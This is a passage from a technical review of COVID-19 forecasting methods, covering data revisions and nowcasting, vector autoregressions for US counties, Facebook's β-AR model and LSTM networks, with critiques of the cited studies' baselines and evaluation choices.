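Forecasts are scored against finalized data because health officials want to know how many cases there really were. A forecast that correctly predicts a faulty first report is of little use to them. Scoring too early can also make forecasts look better than they are. For deaths, Kamarthi and colleagues found that average error was 9.6 lower when they scored forecasts against the first published outcomes instead of the finalized ones.

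The guide compares a real-time backtest, which uses only the data available on each forecast date, with one that uses finalized data throughout. Its example forecasts the share of doctor visits for Covid-like illness, not cases. For California, the real-time forecast of 1 March 2021 starts just above 10%, in line with the rising values available that day. Later revisions cut those values to about 5% and turned the rise into a fall. A model trained on finalized data starts at 5% and looks much more accurate, but nobody could have made that forecast in March 2021. Delphi's developers call good performance on finalized data "a mirage". In Florida, the early data were far too low, so three real-time forecasts from late 2021 were close to zero, while the final values were between 5% and 10%.

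Some researchers openly use finalized data. *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator*, a study of hospital admissions, trained and scored every model on data retrieved on 26 July 2022, and presented this as an idealized setting in which the final numbers were available at once. This is a reasonable test of whether case reports contain useful information in principle, but it can't show how much they would have helped at the time. *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (2026), a critique of an AI-written forecasting program, also focuses on knowledge of later revisions.

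### What finalized data did to the Delphi results

McDonald and colleagues on the Delphi team measured this problem by rerunning their whole study on finalized data. For forecasts seven days ahead, every model's WIS was at least 8% higher (worse) on vintage data than on finalized data. The gap narrowed at longer horizons, probably because those forecasts depend less on the last few days of data. Overall, they found that using finalized data made the models look up to 10% better.

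The distortion from using finalized data is about as large as the improvement from adding an indicator in most regions. A study that tests a new method on finalized data could therefore report a gain no larger than the one from knowing the revisions in advance.

Even the plain autoregression looked better on finalized data, because case rates also changed after publication. The model with Google searches gives a cleaner measure of this effect because it used the same final search data in both runs. Its entire loss of accuracy on vintage data therefore came from revisions to cases.

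Finalized data also changed the ranking of the models. The clearest case involves two claims indicators for Covid-like illness, Doctor Visits and the Change Healthcare version, which tied only on finalized data. The Change Healthcare version clearly beat the plain autoregression on finalized data but lost that advantage on vintage data.

McDonald and colleagues attribute the difference to the heavier backfill in the Change Healthcare data. A linear model multiplies each indicator by a weight, so it multiplies any error in the indicator by the same weight. For example, if a model adds five cases per 100,000 people for every percentage point of visits, and the first reported figure is two points too low, the forecast is ten cases per 100,000 too low.

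Two further results support this explanation. When the team used geometric means, the Change Healthcare version beat the plain autoregression, which suggests that a fairly small number of large errors had worsened its average. It also did well at predicting hotspots, where the model's output is a probability. McDonald and colleagues suggest that the S-shaped curve used to calculate the probability dampens some of the swings in the input. Revisions hurt Doctor Visits least of all the indicators in forecasting, but it was among those they hurt most in hotspot prediction. Researchers therefore can't conclude from one task that an indicator's finalized data is safe to use in another.

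### When only 80% of the cases have arrived

A small example shows why incomplete data are so harmful to a linear model. Suppose a place dates its cases by test and really has 1,000 cases every week. On the day of the forecast, all of last week's cases are in the file but only 80% of this week's, so the file shows 1,000 and then 800. The two-input autoregression in the previous section, with weights of 1.3 and −0.3, forecasts the latest count plus 0.3 times the change from the week before:

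$$800 + 0.3\times(800-1{,}000) = 740$$

Missing reports made the latest count 20% too low, and the model's forecast was 26% too low because it extrapolated the apparent decline. The naive baseline would have forecast 800, the latest reported count. Larger weights make the error worse. The three-input weights that exactly reproduce doubling and halving (3.5, −3.5 and 1) give a forecast of 300.

A nowcast estimates the complete case count before the forecasting model uses it. If 800 cases have been reported and 80% usually arrive by this point, the estimate is 800 ÷ 0.8 = 1,000, and the autoregression then correctly forecasts 1,000. The table repeats the calculation for a rise and a fall.

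| True counts, last week and this week | Counts in the file | Forecast without a nowcast | Forecast with a nowcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 1,000 and 800 | 740 | 1,000 |
| 800 and 1,000 | 800 and 800 | 800 | 1,060 |
| 1,250 and 1,000 | 1,250 and 800 | 665 | 925 |

The second row is probably the most worrying for a health officer, because the missing reports hide the entire 25% rise in cases.

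A nowcast is an estimate. If the share of cases reported on time varies between 70% and 90%, the true count behind a reported 800 could be from 889 to 1,143, and the forecast from 856 to 1,186. A forecaster who treats a nowcast of 1,000 as a known value will make the prediction intervals too narrow.

A backtest that uses only the data available at the time reveals this problem but doesn't solve it. In a snapshot of the data, only the newest counts are substantially incomplete, so the model's weights are fitted mostly to complete counts and then applied to an incomplete one. Reinhart and colleagues recommend training on the initial versions of past values instead, which the archive makes possible. If the latest count has always been 80% complete, its fitted weight can then be 1.625 instead of 1.3, and 1.625 × 800 − 0.3 × 1,000 is again 1,000. The weights then correct for the missing cases,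 as a nowcast would. Forecasters can also leave out the newest data, but then they lose the first signs of a turn in cases.

### Models that learn how data change

McDonald and colleagues did not nowcast their indicators, though they expected nowcasting to help the claims-based models. Other researchers have since built models specifically for revisions.

Back2Future, the neural system of Kamarthi and colleagues, corrects the forecasts of an existing model without needing to know how that model works. It forecasts deaths, not cases. The system first links indicators whose past revisions followed similar paths, even if they come from different states. A recurrent network then reads how each indicator's values have changed since publication, combining information from the linked indicators. A second recurrent network reads the existing model's earlier forecasts together with the first and later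 versions of the outcomes. From all this, the system calculates a correction $\gamma$ between −1 and 1:

$$\text{corrected forecast} = (1+\gamma)\times\text{original forecast}$$

Kamarthi and colleagues tested their method on the Forecast Hub's ensemble and four of the Hub's top models for deaths, retraining it every week on the data available at the time. From January to June 2021, it reduced the ensemble's mean absolute error by about 5% for forecasts two weeks ahead and 4% for four weeks ahead. The gains for the other models ranged from 3% to 10%. Simpler networks without access to revision histories mostly made the forecasts worse, which suggests that the histories helped.

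The gains are useful but modest, and they apply only to single-number forecasts because Kamarthi and colleagues did not test prediction intervals. The paper also has inconsistencies in its dates and results. The final data are dated February 2021, although the test ran until June, and one model's improvement is 11% in the text but 3% to 5% in the table. The results are weak evidence for case forecasting because first death counts were off by only about 5% on average and case counts were revised in different patterns.

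The Delphi group's 2025 method, called Delphi-RF, takes on a narrower task. It estimates what a recent value will become once the reports are in, and leaves the forecast of future weeks to another model. Tang and colleagues again use quantile regression, this time on the logarithms of the counts. For each quantile, the model is roughly

$$\log(\text{final value}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\log(\text{current 7-day average}) + \text{calendar effects} + \text{recent levels} + \text{recent revisions}$$

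The calendar effects cover the day of the week and the first week of the month. The last two terms use the values for one day and seven days earlier, and how much each has been revised since its first release. Training also gives more weight to past situations in which the epidemic's level and trend resembled the current ones.

The researchers have to decide when a value counts as final. If they wait longer, the values are closer to the truth, but the newest usable training example is older. They chose to wait 14 days for Massachusetts cases, 45 for antigen tests and 60 for insurance claims.

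Delphi-RF worked well for Massachusetts case counts between July 2021 and June 2022. One day after a given date, the uncorrected counts for that date had an average error of 2.56 on the logarithmic scale, equivalent to a final count about 13 times the first figure. Delphi-RF cut the error to 0.12, or about 13%. The uncorrected error may overstate the problem forecasters face in practice, because Tang and colleagues treat a day without a published figure as a zero. Delphi-RF helped most in the first few days, since most of the cases were reported soon afterwards. Claims counts take longer to stabilize, and after 14 days the uncorrected counts were still off by about 20%, while Delphi-RF's estimates were off by 11% to 13%.

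Tang and colleagues also compared Delphi-RF with NobBS and Epinowcast, two established Bayesian programs for nowcasting counts. On the daily Covid-19 data, Delphi-RF was more accurate than NobBS and about as accurate as Epinowcast. It was also much faster than both, which matters to a group that has to correct many indicators in 50 states every day. For Massachusetts cases, it took about 7 seconds to train each week and 0.4 seconds per estimate, while NobBS took 24 seconds per estimate and Epinowcast nearly 7 minutes.

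Delphi-RF did worst during the Omicron wave, when infections reached record levels and reporting patterns changed abruptly. Any method that learns from past revisions has this weakness. In the example above, suppose a surge overwhelms the laboratories and only 60% of the latest cases arrive on time. The file shows 600, a nowcast still based on 80% gives 750, and the autoregression forecasts 675 instead of 1,000. Tang and colleagues propose an alert to detect such reporting changes early, but they have not built one. They also did not test whether their corrected values improve forecasts of cases one to four weeks ahead.

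Neural networks can also nowcast cases directly. Guan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Epidemic Analyses with Privacy-Preserving Integration of Sensitive Data*, combined neural networks with a model of how infections spread between age groups. Their system estimated final case counts from provisional ones with a root-mean-square error at least 20% lower than an LSTM's in Bogotá and about 82% lower in the United States. The American gap is so large that it may be due mostly to the LSTM performing poorly. Guan and colleagues averaged only four training runs for each place and did not compare their system with NobBS or Epinowcast.

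### Real-time and final estimates in New Zealand

During New Zealand's 2025 winter, Plank, Young and colleagues sent health officials 15 weekly reports between 6 June and 3 October. In *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), they compared their real-time estimates of the trend in Covid-19 cases with estimates from the data as they stood on 23 October. Confirmed cases peaked at only about 28 a day nationwide, because most laboratory testing took place in hospitals.

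The real-time estimates of cases agreed fairly well with the final estimates, and their 95% ranges overlapped. The largest disagreement came in late July, when the reports made cases appear to fall faster than they really were. The latest counts had shown a false decline like the one in the worked example, and officials revised them substantially upwards a week later.

Another possible cause was that estimates made in July lacked the August data, which help to show where the trend was going. Plank and colleagues separated this effect from that of the revisions by refitting the model to the final data, cut off at the same dates as in the original reports. This confirmed that the revisions had biased the July estimates downwards.

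Covid-19 hospital admissions were harder to estimate than cases. Officials usually revised a day's case count at most once, in the following week, but kept revising admissions throughout the season. They added some patients late and removed others after deciding that Covid-19 was not the reason for the admission. In most weeks the real-time estimates of admissions were too high, so raising them to account for missing reports would have made them less accurate.

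Plank and colleagues used a separate model to forecast cases up to 28 days ahead. Its 95% intervals contained 99.5% of the outcomes, and the team calls them overly conservative, meaning wider than necessary. Wide intervals can contain the outcome even when the central forecast is biased, so the high coverage doesn't mean that the revisions were harmless.

Plank and colleagues did not correct for revisions during the season because they had only one version of the data from earlier years, which did not show how the numbers had changed. They now have 15 weekly versions from 2025 and plan to use them to estimate final counts from those first reported.

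## Vector autoregressions, from New York counties to Facebook's neural version

The Delphi autoregression forecasts each region from only that region's own history, whereas a vector autoregression (VAR) can also use rising cases in neighboring counties. Economists have used VARs since 1980, when Christopher Sims proposed them as a simpler alternative to forecasting systems with hundreds of equations. During the pandemic, several groups tried them on Covid-19.

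### The equation and its two uses

For $m$ series and $p$ past values of each, the forecast is

$$\hat{\mathbf y}_{t+1} = \mathbf c + A_0\,\mathbf y_t + A_1\,\mathbf y_{t-1} + \dots + A_{p-1}\,\mathbf y_{t-p+1}$$

Row $i$, column $j$ of the table $A_0$ holds the weight that series $j$'s latest value gets in the forecast of series $i$. The diagonal holds each series' weight on its own latest value. If every off-diagonal weight is zero, the model becomes $m$ separate autoregressions. For longer horizons, the usual method is the step-by-step one that the Delphi team avoided.

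Forecasters most often use vector autoregressions to link case counts in different places. Suppose a city has 100 cases a week and its suburb 50, and the suburb's equation puts a weight of 0.8 on its own count and 0.1 on the city's. The suburb's forecast is 50. If the city's count doubles to 200, the forecast rises to 60, even though the suburb's own count hasn't changed. An autoregression that used only the suburb's past counts would miss this. But the link helps only if the city's wave comes first. If cases rise in both places in the same week, the suburb's own count already shows the rise, and the city's count is little more than a second noisy measurement of it.

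A VAR can also link different indicators for one place, such as cases and hospital patients. *Vector Autoregression for Forecasting the Number of COVID-19 Cases* (Latorre, Nakamura and colleagues, 2023) combined case counts in the Philippines' National Capital Region with measures of people's movements and of public interest in the risk of infection. *A Vector Autoregression Prediction Model for COVID-19 Outbreak* (Wang, Zhou and Chen, 2021) used a VAR for positive cases in the whole United States. Because people usually test positive before they enter hospital or die, case counts should improve forecasts of hospital patients or deaths more than those figures improve forecasts of cases.

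### Counting the coefficients

Each of the $p$ tables contains $m^2$ weights. With the $m$ constants, the model has $m^2p + m$ coefficients, a total that grows with the square of the number of places.

| Places | Past values of each | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 7 counties | 3 | 154 |
| 7 counties | 8 | 399 |
| 50 states and Washington, DC | 3 | 7,854 |
| 3,143 counties | 1 | 9,881,592 |

A year of weekly counts for the 51 jurisdictions contains only 2,652 numbers. Each jurisdiction's equation has 154 coefficients but only 49 usable weeks to fit them to, so ordinary least squares can reproduce every past count exactly, including the noise. Infinitely many sets of coefficients do this, and most of them would forecast very poorly. The problem is far worse for counties, where there are about 60 coefficients for every number in a year of data. Daily counts supply more rows, but seven daily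 counts carry much less than seven times the information of one weekly total.

### Penalties, distance and shared weights

The standard remedy is the lasso, the $\ell_1$ penalty that the Delphi team tried on its small model with little effect. A penalty like this is necessary in a large VAR because it removes many of the links by setting their weights to exactly zero.

An ordinary lasso treats a link between neighbouring counties and a link between Maine and Arizona as equally plausible. Wang, Safikhani and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Estimation in High-Dimensional Vector Auto-Regressive Models using Spatio-Temporal Information*, instead penalize a weight more heavily the further apart the two places are and the older the past value is. One version of their penalty multiplies the absolute size of each weight by

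$$\exp\!\left(c\,\frac{\ell\, d_{ij}}{p\, d_{\max}}\right)$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between places $i$ and $j$, $d_{\max}$ is the largest distance in the data, and $\ell$ counts how many steps back the value lies. The constant $c$ comes from cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that predicts held-out data best. If $c$ is 3, a place's own past has a multiplier of 1 and the oldest value from the most distant place has one of about 20. A distant link can survive, but only if it improves the fit a lot. The method found more sensible networks than the ordinary lasso on simulated data and on road traffic in Des Moines, Iowa. The paper has no Covid-19 test.

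A blunter method is to rule out most links in advance. Zhu, Bukharin and colleagues (2020), in *High-resolution Spatio-temporal Model for County-level COVID-19 Activity*, modelled weekly cases and deaths together in 3,144 counties, using the previous two weeks' data. With every link included, these 6,288 series would have needed 79,077,916 coefficients, including 28 for mobility and population, but they counted only 84,888 data points. They therefore kept only links between adjacent counties and links to or from ten "hubs", the counties of big cities such as Chicago, Atlanta and Miami. They also ruled out any effect of past deaths on future cases.

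Zhu and colleagues report that this left fewer than 80,000 coefficients. That looks too low, because under their rule the hub links alone fill 62,780 cells in each of the model's six tables. They may have counted only one table. Either way, there were too many coefficients for ordinary least squares, so they added an elastic net, which combines the lasso with a penalty on squared weights.

We can learn little about case forecasts from their results. They gave deaths 90% of the weight in training because they considered case counts too noisy, and their forecasts of new weeks were for deaths. Those forecasts were competitive with four well-known models. Removing the links between counties raised the average error for deaths from 1.63 to 1.99 per county and week, but they measured this on the data they had used to fit the model, where extra coefficients nearly always reduce the error.

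Sharing weights between places reduces their number even further. *Modeling the spread of COVID‐19 in New York City*, a study of weekly cases by ZIP code from September 2020 to February 2021, models each area's cases from its own past cases and the average across bordering areas. An area with six neighbours then needs one weight for them instead of six, and all areas can use the same one. The Delphi model goes furthest, with one set of weights for 306 regions and no links between regions.

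### Seven New York counties in 2020

A VAR covering only seven places needs none of these techniques. *Regional forecasting of COVID-19 caseload by non-parametric regression* (Shang, Galow and Galow, 2021) uses daily case counts from March to 23 July 2020 for seven counties in and around New York City: Manhattan (officially New York County), the Bronx, Brooklyn (Kings County), Queens, Nassau, Rockland and Westchester. Despite the word "non-parametric" in the title, the model is an ordinary linear regression on the logarithms of the counts.

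Each county's equation began with 21 inputs, the counts in all seven counties one, two and three days earlier. A computer then dropped inputs one at a time for as long as this improved the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a measure that improves with a closer fit and worsens with each added coefficient. Manhattan's final equation kept ten inputs. The largest weight, 0.53, is on Manhattan's own count the day before, which makes sense. But the count in Brooklyn two days earlier has a weight of −0.27, so 10% more cases there would lower Manhattan's forecast by about 2.5%. Because the seven series rise and fall together, many combinations of positive and negative weights fit almost equally well. The individual weights therefore mean very little, and the negative one shouldn't be interpreted as an effect of Brooklyn on Manhattan.

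Shang and colleagues then forecast the period up to 9 October, about 11 weeks. The average error ranged from 22 cases a day in Nassau to 89 in Queens, which they consider manageable for a county's health services. They note that these errors were smaller than those on the data used to fit the model, but that isn't very reassuring because the fitting period included the spring wave, when counts and therefore errors were much larger.

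The study has no naive baseline, so its errors are hard to judge. In Nassau, daily cases had fallen as low as 26 in June, and the model forecast a gradual rise to about 105 by October. An average error of 22 is not small on that scale, and a forecast of no change might have had a similar error. The forecast horizon is also not entirely clear. Shang and colleagues describe an 11-week simulation from the July data, but when they discuss the charts they refer to predictions one step ahead, which would be much easier to make.

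The main limitation, which Shang and colleagues acknowledge, is that cases in the region changed slowly that summer, so they could not test how the model would handle a surge like those in Florida and Texas. The one hint they had was discouraging, since the forecast kept rising gradually when cases in Rockland jumped in early October. They still conclude that the VAR significantly improves on standard epidemic models, although they did not run any of those models on the same counties and dates.

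### The same counties in the summer of 2021

Kitaoka and Takahashi published *Improved prediction of new COVID-19 cases using a simple vector autoregressive model* in *Biology Methods and Protocols* in December 2022. To supply the missing comparison, they tested a VAR on the same seven counties against 11 models whose county forecasts the CDC had published. These included the Hub's ensemble, Carnegie Mellon's autoregression, Facebook's model and a random walk from the University of Georgia, which was the closest of the 11 to a naive baseline.

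They criticized the earlier model's three-day memory as arbitrary and considered up to 14 days. Three statistical criteria gave different lengths of 14, 8 and 3 days. They chose 8 because it matched their estimate of how long a case takes to lead to the next reported one. Eight days might work simply because they include the same weekday a week earlier, which a three-day memory does not.

The VAR made four-week forecasts of daily cases from 28 June, 5 July and 12 July 2021. Its average error was between 13% and 39% in Manhattan, the Bronx, Brooklyn, Queens and Nassau, and between 35% and 230% in Rockland and Westchester, where there were fewer cases. Kitaoka and Takahashi "strongly recommend" the VAR, reporting that it was much more accurate than the 11 other models in the first five counties and comparable with them in the other two.

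That conclusion is much stronger than the test supports. The three forecast periods overlap, so they cover a single six-week episode in one metropolitan area. The VAR also had the benefit of hindsight, because it used data downloaded afterwards, while the Hub teams had forecast in real time. Kitaoka and Takahashi chose the model's lag length using a sample of more than 500 days, which must include some of the days they were forecasting, since the series was not yet that long when the last forecast began. They also kept raw counts instead of logarithms because logarithms had given poor forecasts in the big-city counties, which they could know only after seeing the results.

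Worse, the comparison may have mixed weekly and daily counts. The Hub's case forecasts were weekly totals, but Kitaoka and Takahashi describe them as forecasts for "4 specific days", 3, 10, 17 and 24 July, which are the Saturdays on which the Hub's weeks ended. The paper doesn't mention converting the totals to daily counts. If they weren't converted, the other models' errors are in cases per week and the VAR's are in cases per day, which would make the VAR look up to seven times better than it was. The result for Rockland makes this more plausible, because the VAR's forecasts there were off by 230% on average in the first test, and it is hard to believe that 11 established models did about equally badly.

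Kitaoka and Takahashi credit the VAR's success to its links between counties. People can pass on Covid-19 before they have symptoms, so they carry it across county lines, and the other counties' case counts should capture this. The explanation is reasonable, but they did not test it. They could have done so by removing the other counties from each equation and checking whether the forecasts got worse.

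### One series or several

A broader comparison suggests that they often wouldn't. Assad, Cara and Ortega-Mier (2022), in *Comparing Short-Term Univariate and Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting Models in Infectious Disease Outbreak*, forecast daily cases in five health regions of Rio de Janeiro, five regions of Italy and four American states (California, Arizona, Nevada and Oregon). They chose these places because links between regions might matter more in one country than another. Italy had imposed common national rules, the American states had set their own, and the Rio regions lie much closer together than the others.

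They fitted six kinds of model that use only a place's own past, including exponential smoothing, autoregressive models with moving averages, and two small neural networks. They compared these with two models that link the places within each country, a VAR and a multivariate state-space model, which estimates hidden trends behind the counts. They trained every model on 341 days of data and forecast the next 28. The models that used only a place's own past had the lowest error in almost all of the 14 places, even though counts within each country were strongly correlated.

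Strong correlation means that case counts in these places rose and fell together, so a neighbour's past counts contain little information that a place's own do not, while the extra weights still add noise. A neighbour's counts can improve the forecast only if they rise or fall earlier.

The study also gives an example of overfitting. Among the single-series models, a neural network fit the training data most closely in all 14 places but had the lowest error over the 28 test days in only five. When Assad and colleagues gave the models each new week of data and forecast seven days at a time, neural networks performed best in only two places.

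The test covers one 28-day period in each place, so the ranking in any one region could easily be luck. Assad and colleagues used data collected afterwards and did not include a forecast of no change. Their VAR was an ordinary one, and a version with penalties or distances might have done better. Still, their study is better evidence than either New York study on whether links help, because it compares models with and without links.

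### How a weak baseline misleads

Even a study with a naive baseline can mislead if the baseline ignores the days of the week. Toutiaee, Sivaraja and colleagues (2021), in *Improving COVID-19 Forecasting using eXogenous Variables*, forecast deaths, not cases. They used American data from 26 February 2020 to 7 March 2021, with the last 140 days for testing. Their VAR is of the second kind, linking daily deaths to the numbers of patients in hospital, in intensive care and on ventilators. They compared it with several other models, including an LSTM fed by a graph network, a neural network that combines information from linked states. The baseline was a random walk, which forecasts that deaths on each future day will equal today's.

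The errors below are for national deaths, as symmetric percentages: each error is divided by the average of the forecast and the outcome.

| Days ahead | Random walk | VAR | Graph network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.2 | 15.1 | 28.9 |
| 4 | 54.2 | 16.5 | 32.3 |
| 7 | 18.2 | 16.8 | 34.0 |
| 11 | 53.6 | 19.9 | 32.1 |
| 14 | 24.3 | 20.2 | 32.8 |
| Average of days 1–14 | 41.3 | 18.0 | 35.5 |

The random walk's forecasts are three times better at seven days ahead than at four, but this is an artifact of weekday reporting. Four days after a Sunday is a Thursday, when states report far more deaths, while seven days after is another Sunday. Toutiaee and colleagues corrected for this in the VAR by fitting it to the change from the same weekday a week earlier, but they didn't apply the correction to the random walk baseline.

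At four days, the VAR's error is 70% lower than the baseline's, and the graph network's is 40% lower. At seven days, the VAR's advantage shrinks to 8%, and the graph network's error is nearly twice the baseline's.

A fairer baseline would forecast each day to equal the latest count from the same weekday. Up to seven days ahead, that is the count from a week before the forecast day, so the error should be about 18.2 throughout. For days 8 to 14 it should be about 24.3, for an overall average of roughly 21. The VAR's average error is about 15% lower than this and the graph network's about 67% higher, though the graph network appears to beat the original baseline on the published averages.

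The results for individual states are less kind to the VAR. Toutiaee and colleagues list six large states, and at seven days the random walk had a slightly lower error than the VAR in five of them (California, Texas, Georgia, Illinois and Pennsylvania). Only in New York was the VAR ahead. (In the text, they say that the random walk was also slightly better than the other models nationally at 7 and 14 days, but their own table shows the VAR and two others ahead of it.)

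The best national model, ahead of both the VAR and the graph network, was a seasonal autoregression for deaths with the numbers of hospital and intensive-care patients as added inputs. Its average error was 14.5. But its equation uses hospital numbers from the same day as the deaths, so a forecast for two weeks ahead needs the hospital numbers for two weeks ahead. A VAR would forecast those numbers itself, but Toutiaee and colleagues don't explain where they got this model's hospital numbers. If they used the real numbers, the model had information that no forecaster could have had, which would explain why its error hardly grew, from 13.3 at one day to 15.2 at 14 days.

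The Hub's naive baseline for cases avoids the weekday flaw because it uses weekly totals. When a study scores daily forecasts against "same as today", the flaw makes its improvements over the baseline look far too large at most horizons.

### Facebook's neural version

In September 2020, Le, Ibrahim and colleagues at Facebook AI Research combined a VAR with a recurrent neural network to forecast cases in American counties. They presented the model, β-AR, in *Neural Relational Autoregression for High-Resolution COVID-19 Forecasting*. The VAR describes how the disease spreads in general, and the neural network describes how local conditions slow it down.

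The expected number of new cases in county $i$ on the next day is

$$\lambda_{i,t} = \beta_{i,t}\,\sum_{\ell=0}^{p-1}\sum_{j=1}^{m} w^{(\ell)}_{ij}\;y_{j,t-\ell}$$

The double sum is the VAR part, a weighted total of recent cases in all counties. Its weights don't change over time and can't be negative, so more cases in one county can never lower the forecast for another, the way Brooklyn's cases lowered Manhattan's forecast. The factor $\beta_{i,t}$, between 0 and 1, is the brake, which can change every day and differs between counties.

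For example, a county might have 100 cases today and its neighbour 400. With one past value, and weights of 1.1 on the county's own count and 0.05 on its neighbour's, the VAR part gives 110 + 20 = 130. This is multiplied by $\beta$, which might be 1 if people are moving around freely, for a forecast of 130, or 0.7 if they are mostly staying at home, for a forecast of 91.

A recurrent network calculates the brake each day from surveys of Covid-like symptoms, movement data from Facebook and Google, the share of doctor visits related to Covid-19, the number of tests, and the weather. Case counts enter the model only through the VAR part. All counties share one network, so the team could train it on all their histories together.

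The outcome varies around $\lambda$ according to a negative binomial distribution, a distribution for counts whose variance can be much larger than its mean. The simpler Poisson distribution requires the two to be equal, and county case counts fluctuate far more than that allows.

### Pulling counties together instead of apart

To give every pair of counties a weight, β-AR would need about 9.9 million coefficients for each set of links. Le and colleagues encouraged these links, whereas most researchers would use a lasso to remove nearly all of them.

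Le and colleagues start from Granger causality, an idea from economics. One series "Granger-causes" another if its past improves forecasts of the other beyond what the rest of the available data can do, whether or not it has any real causal effect. Counties differ in their policies, habits and weather, but the virus is the same everywhere. Le and colleagues therefore argue that once the brake has accounted for local differences, what happens in one county should help predict what happens in many others. Links between counties should then be common, and a model with few of them has probably not separated local conditions from the disease.

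To build this in, they wrote the weight between two different counties as

$$w_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_{ij}}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij}\sim N(\mu,\sigma^2)$$

The first formula turns any number $\alpha_{ij}$ into a weight between 0 and 1. An $\alpha$ of 0 gives 0.5, and −5 gives 0.007. Under the second formula, the $\alpha$s should cluster around a common value $\mu$, so each $\alpha_{ij}$ incurs a penalty of $(\alpha_{ij}-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2$ during training. This penalty pulls an uncertain link towards the typical link rather than towards zero, as a lasso would. The team could make links stronger or weaker overall by changing $\mu$, and more or less alike by changing $\sigma$.

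For each forecast date, the team held back the last 21 days of data, trained versions of the model with different settings on the rest, and picked the version with the lowest error on those 21 days. They then retrained it on all the data up to the forecast date. The model predicts one day at a time, so it uses its forecasts for earlier days to predict later ones. It holds the symptom surveys, movement data and other inputs at their last known values. Le and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how far ahead the model can usefully forecast.

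### What Facebook reported

Le and colleagues compared β-AR with 15 county-level models from the Forecast Hub, using forecasts made since 5 July 2020. β-AR ranked first by mean absolute error, averaged over all dates, at every horizon. It was the best or close to it on individual dates, while the other models' ranks varied much more. For May and June, before the Hub collected county forecasts, they compared β-AR with models from Google Cloud AI and Columbia University at 7 and 14 days ahead, and it usually came first.

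They also removed parts of the model one at a time. Without links between counties, it gave acceptable forecasts for a day or two, but its error relative to the full model then grew exponentially with the horizon. Removing the special penalty on the links reduced accuracy much less, though the effect was substantial from about 13 days onwards. Replacing the negative binomial distribution with a Poisson made the forecasts worse at every horizon, probably because the network then fitted random fluctuations.

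The first of these results looks like the strongest evidence in this literature that links between places matter, but it applies only to a model that repeats a daily step. Such a model compounds its errors, so if its growth is 5% a day too fast, its forecast after 21 days is 2.8 times what it should be. Links to many other counties may help mainly by steadying that growth rate. The pooled Delphi model, which predicts each horizon directly, did well in the same year without links. Forecasting models in general may therefore not need them, although β-AR clearly did.

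The comparison with the Hub has a familiar weakness, because Le and colleagues forecast retrospectively, using data downloaded in September, while the Hub teams forecast in real time. The 15 competing models also did not include a naive baseline, so β-AR beat other models but may not have beaten a forecast that repeated last week's number. The missing baseline matters more for counties than for states, because many epidemic models did poorly on small, noisy counts.

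Le and colleagues also didn't test how well the model estimates uncertainty. Its negative binomial distribution can produce prediction intervals, but they scored only the central forecasts, by mean absolute error and a similar measure based on squared errors. Both measures give most of their weight to the largest counties. The CDC later published Facebook's forecasts among others, and the next section covers an independent comparison of county models that included β-AR.

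## Recurrent and graph neural networks for US counties

Facebook's model used a recurrent network only to adjust a vector autoregression, while other groups had a neural network produce the whole forecast. For US counties, they mostly used either an LSTM, which processes a county's history week by week, or a graph network, which also passes information between connected counties.

### How an LSTM turns past counts into a forecast

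Wang, Adiga and colleagues (2020), in *Examining Deep Learning Models with Multiple Data Sources for COVID-19 Forecasting*, used several recurrent networks to forecast weekly cases up to four weeks ahead. The simplest updates its summary of the past at each step with

$$\mathbf h_t = \tanh(W\mathbf x_t + U\mathbf h_{t-1} + \mathbf b)$$

The list $\mathbf x_t$ contains the week's inputs, such as the case count and the testing rate, and $\mathbf h_t$ is the summary. Training sets the weights in $W$ and $U$ and the constants in $\mathbf b$. The function $\tanh$ maps any number to one between −1 and 1, which makes the model nonlinear.

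The drawback is that old information fades quickly. If the network carries half of its summary forward each week, only 0.2% of what it took in nine weeks ago is left. An LSTM therefore keeps a separate memory $c$, which it updates with

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde c_t, \qquad h_t = o_t\tanh(c_t)$$

The multipliers $f$, $i$ and $o$, called gates, are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recalculates every week from the new inputs and its previous output. The forget gate $f$ sets how much of the old memory to keep, the input gate $i$ sets how much of the new information $\tilde c$ to add, and the output gate $o$ sets how much of the result to pass on. If the old memory is 0.8, the new information is 0.6, and the gates are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7, the new memory is 0.72 + 0.30 = 1.02 and the output is 0.7 × tanh(1.02), or about 0.54. If the forget gate stays at 0.9, 39% of a memory remains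 after nine weeks. After the final week, an ordinary layer of weights converts the output into a case count.

An LSTM's gates depend on its inputs, so the same count can lead to different forecasts. An LSTM could learn that 200 cases are usually followed by 300 the next week if people are moving around freely, but by 150 if they have been staying at home for a month. A linear autoregression gives the same weight to the 200 both times.

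### COVID-LSTM

Lucas, Vahedi and Karimzadeh (2021), in *A spatiotemporal machine learning approach to forecasting COVID-19 incidence*, applied this design to weekly new cases in the counties of the 48 contiguous states. The three geographers at the University of Colorado Boulder called their model COVID-LSTM. For each county it takes in the current week and the nine weeks before it, with ten numbers for each week:

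- the new cases, and a monthly average of the cumulative total, both from Johns Hopkins
- two Facebook measures of movement inside the county (the share of people who stayed put, and the change in movement since February 2020), each with its rate of change
- the average level and the weekly change of "social proximity to cases"
- the average minimum and maximum temperature.

Social proximity to cases is how the model learns about other counties. It is a weighted average of the case rates everywhere else, with weights based on Facebook friendships:

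$$\mathrm{SPC}_{i,t} = \sum_{j} \text{case rate}_{j,t}\times\frac{\mathrm{SC}_{ij}}{\sum_{h}\mathrm{SC}_{ih}}$$

Here $\mathrm{SC}_{ij}$ is the number of friendships between Facebook users in counties $i$ and $j$, divided by the number of possible friendships between them. If a county has equally strong ties to two others, with 20 and 40 cases per 10,000 people, its social proximity to cases is 30. A vector autoregression would have to estimate the strength of each link from the case counts, whereas Lucas and colleagues took it from Facebook and summarized more than 3,000 possible links in two numbers a week.

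A single network is trained on data from all counties. It has two LSTM layers of 64 units each and a smaller fully connected layer, with about 54,000 weights in total. At the start of the test, each county had about 30 weeks of data, which gives about 20 training examples per county for one-week forecasts. That makes roughly 60,000 examples in all, but consecutive examples from the same county share nine of their ten weeks.

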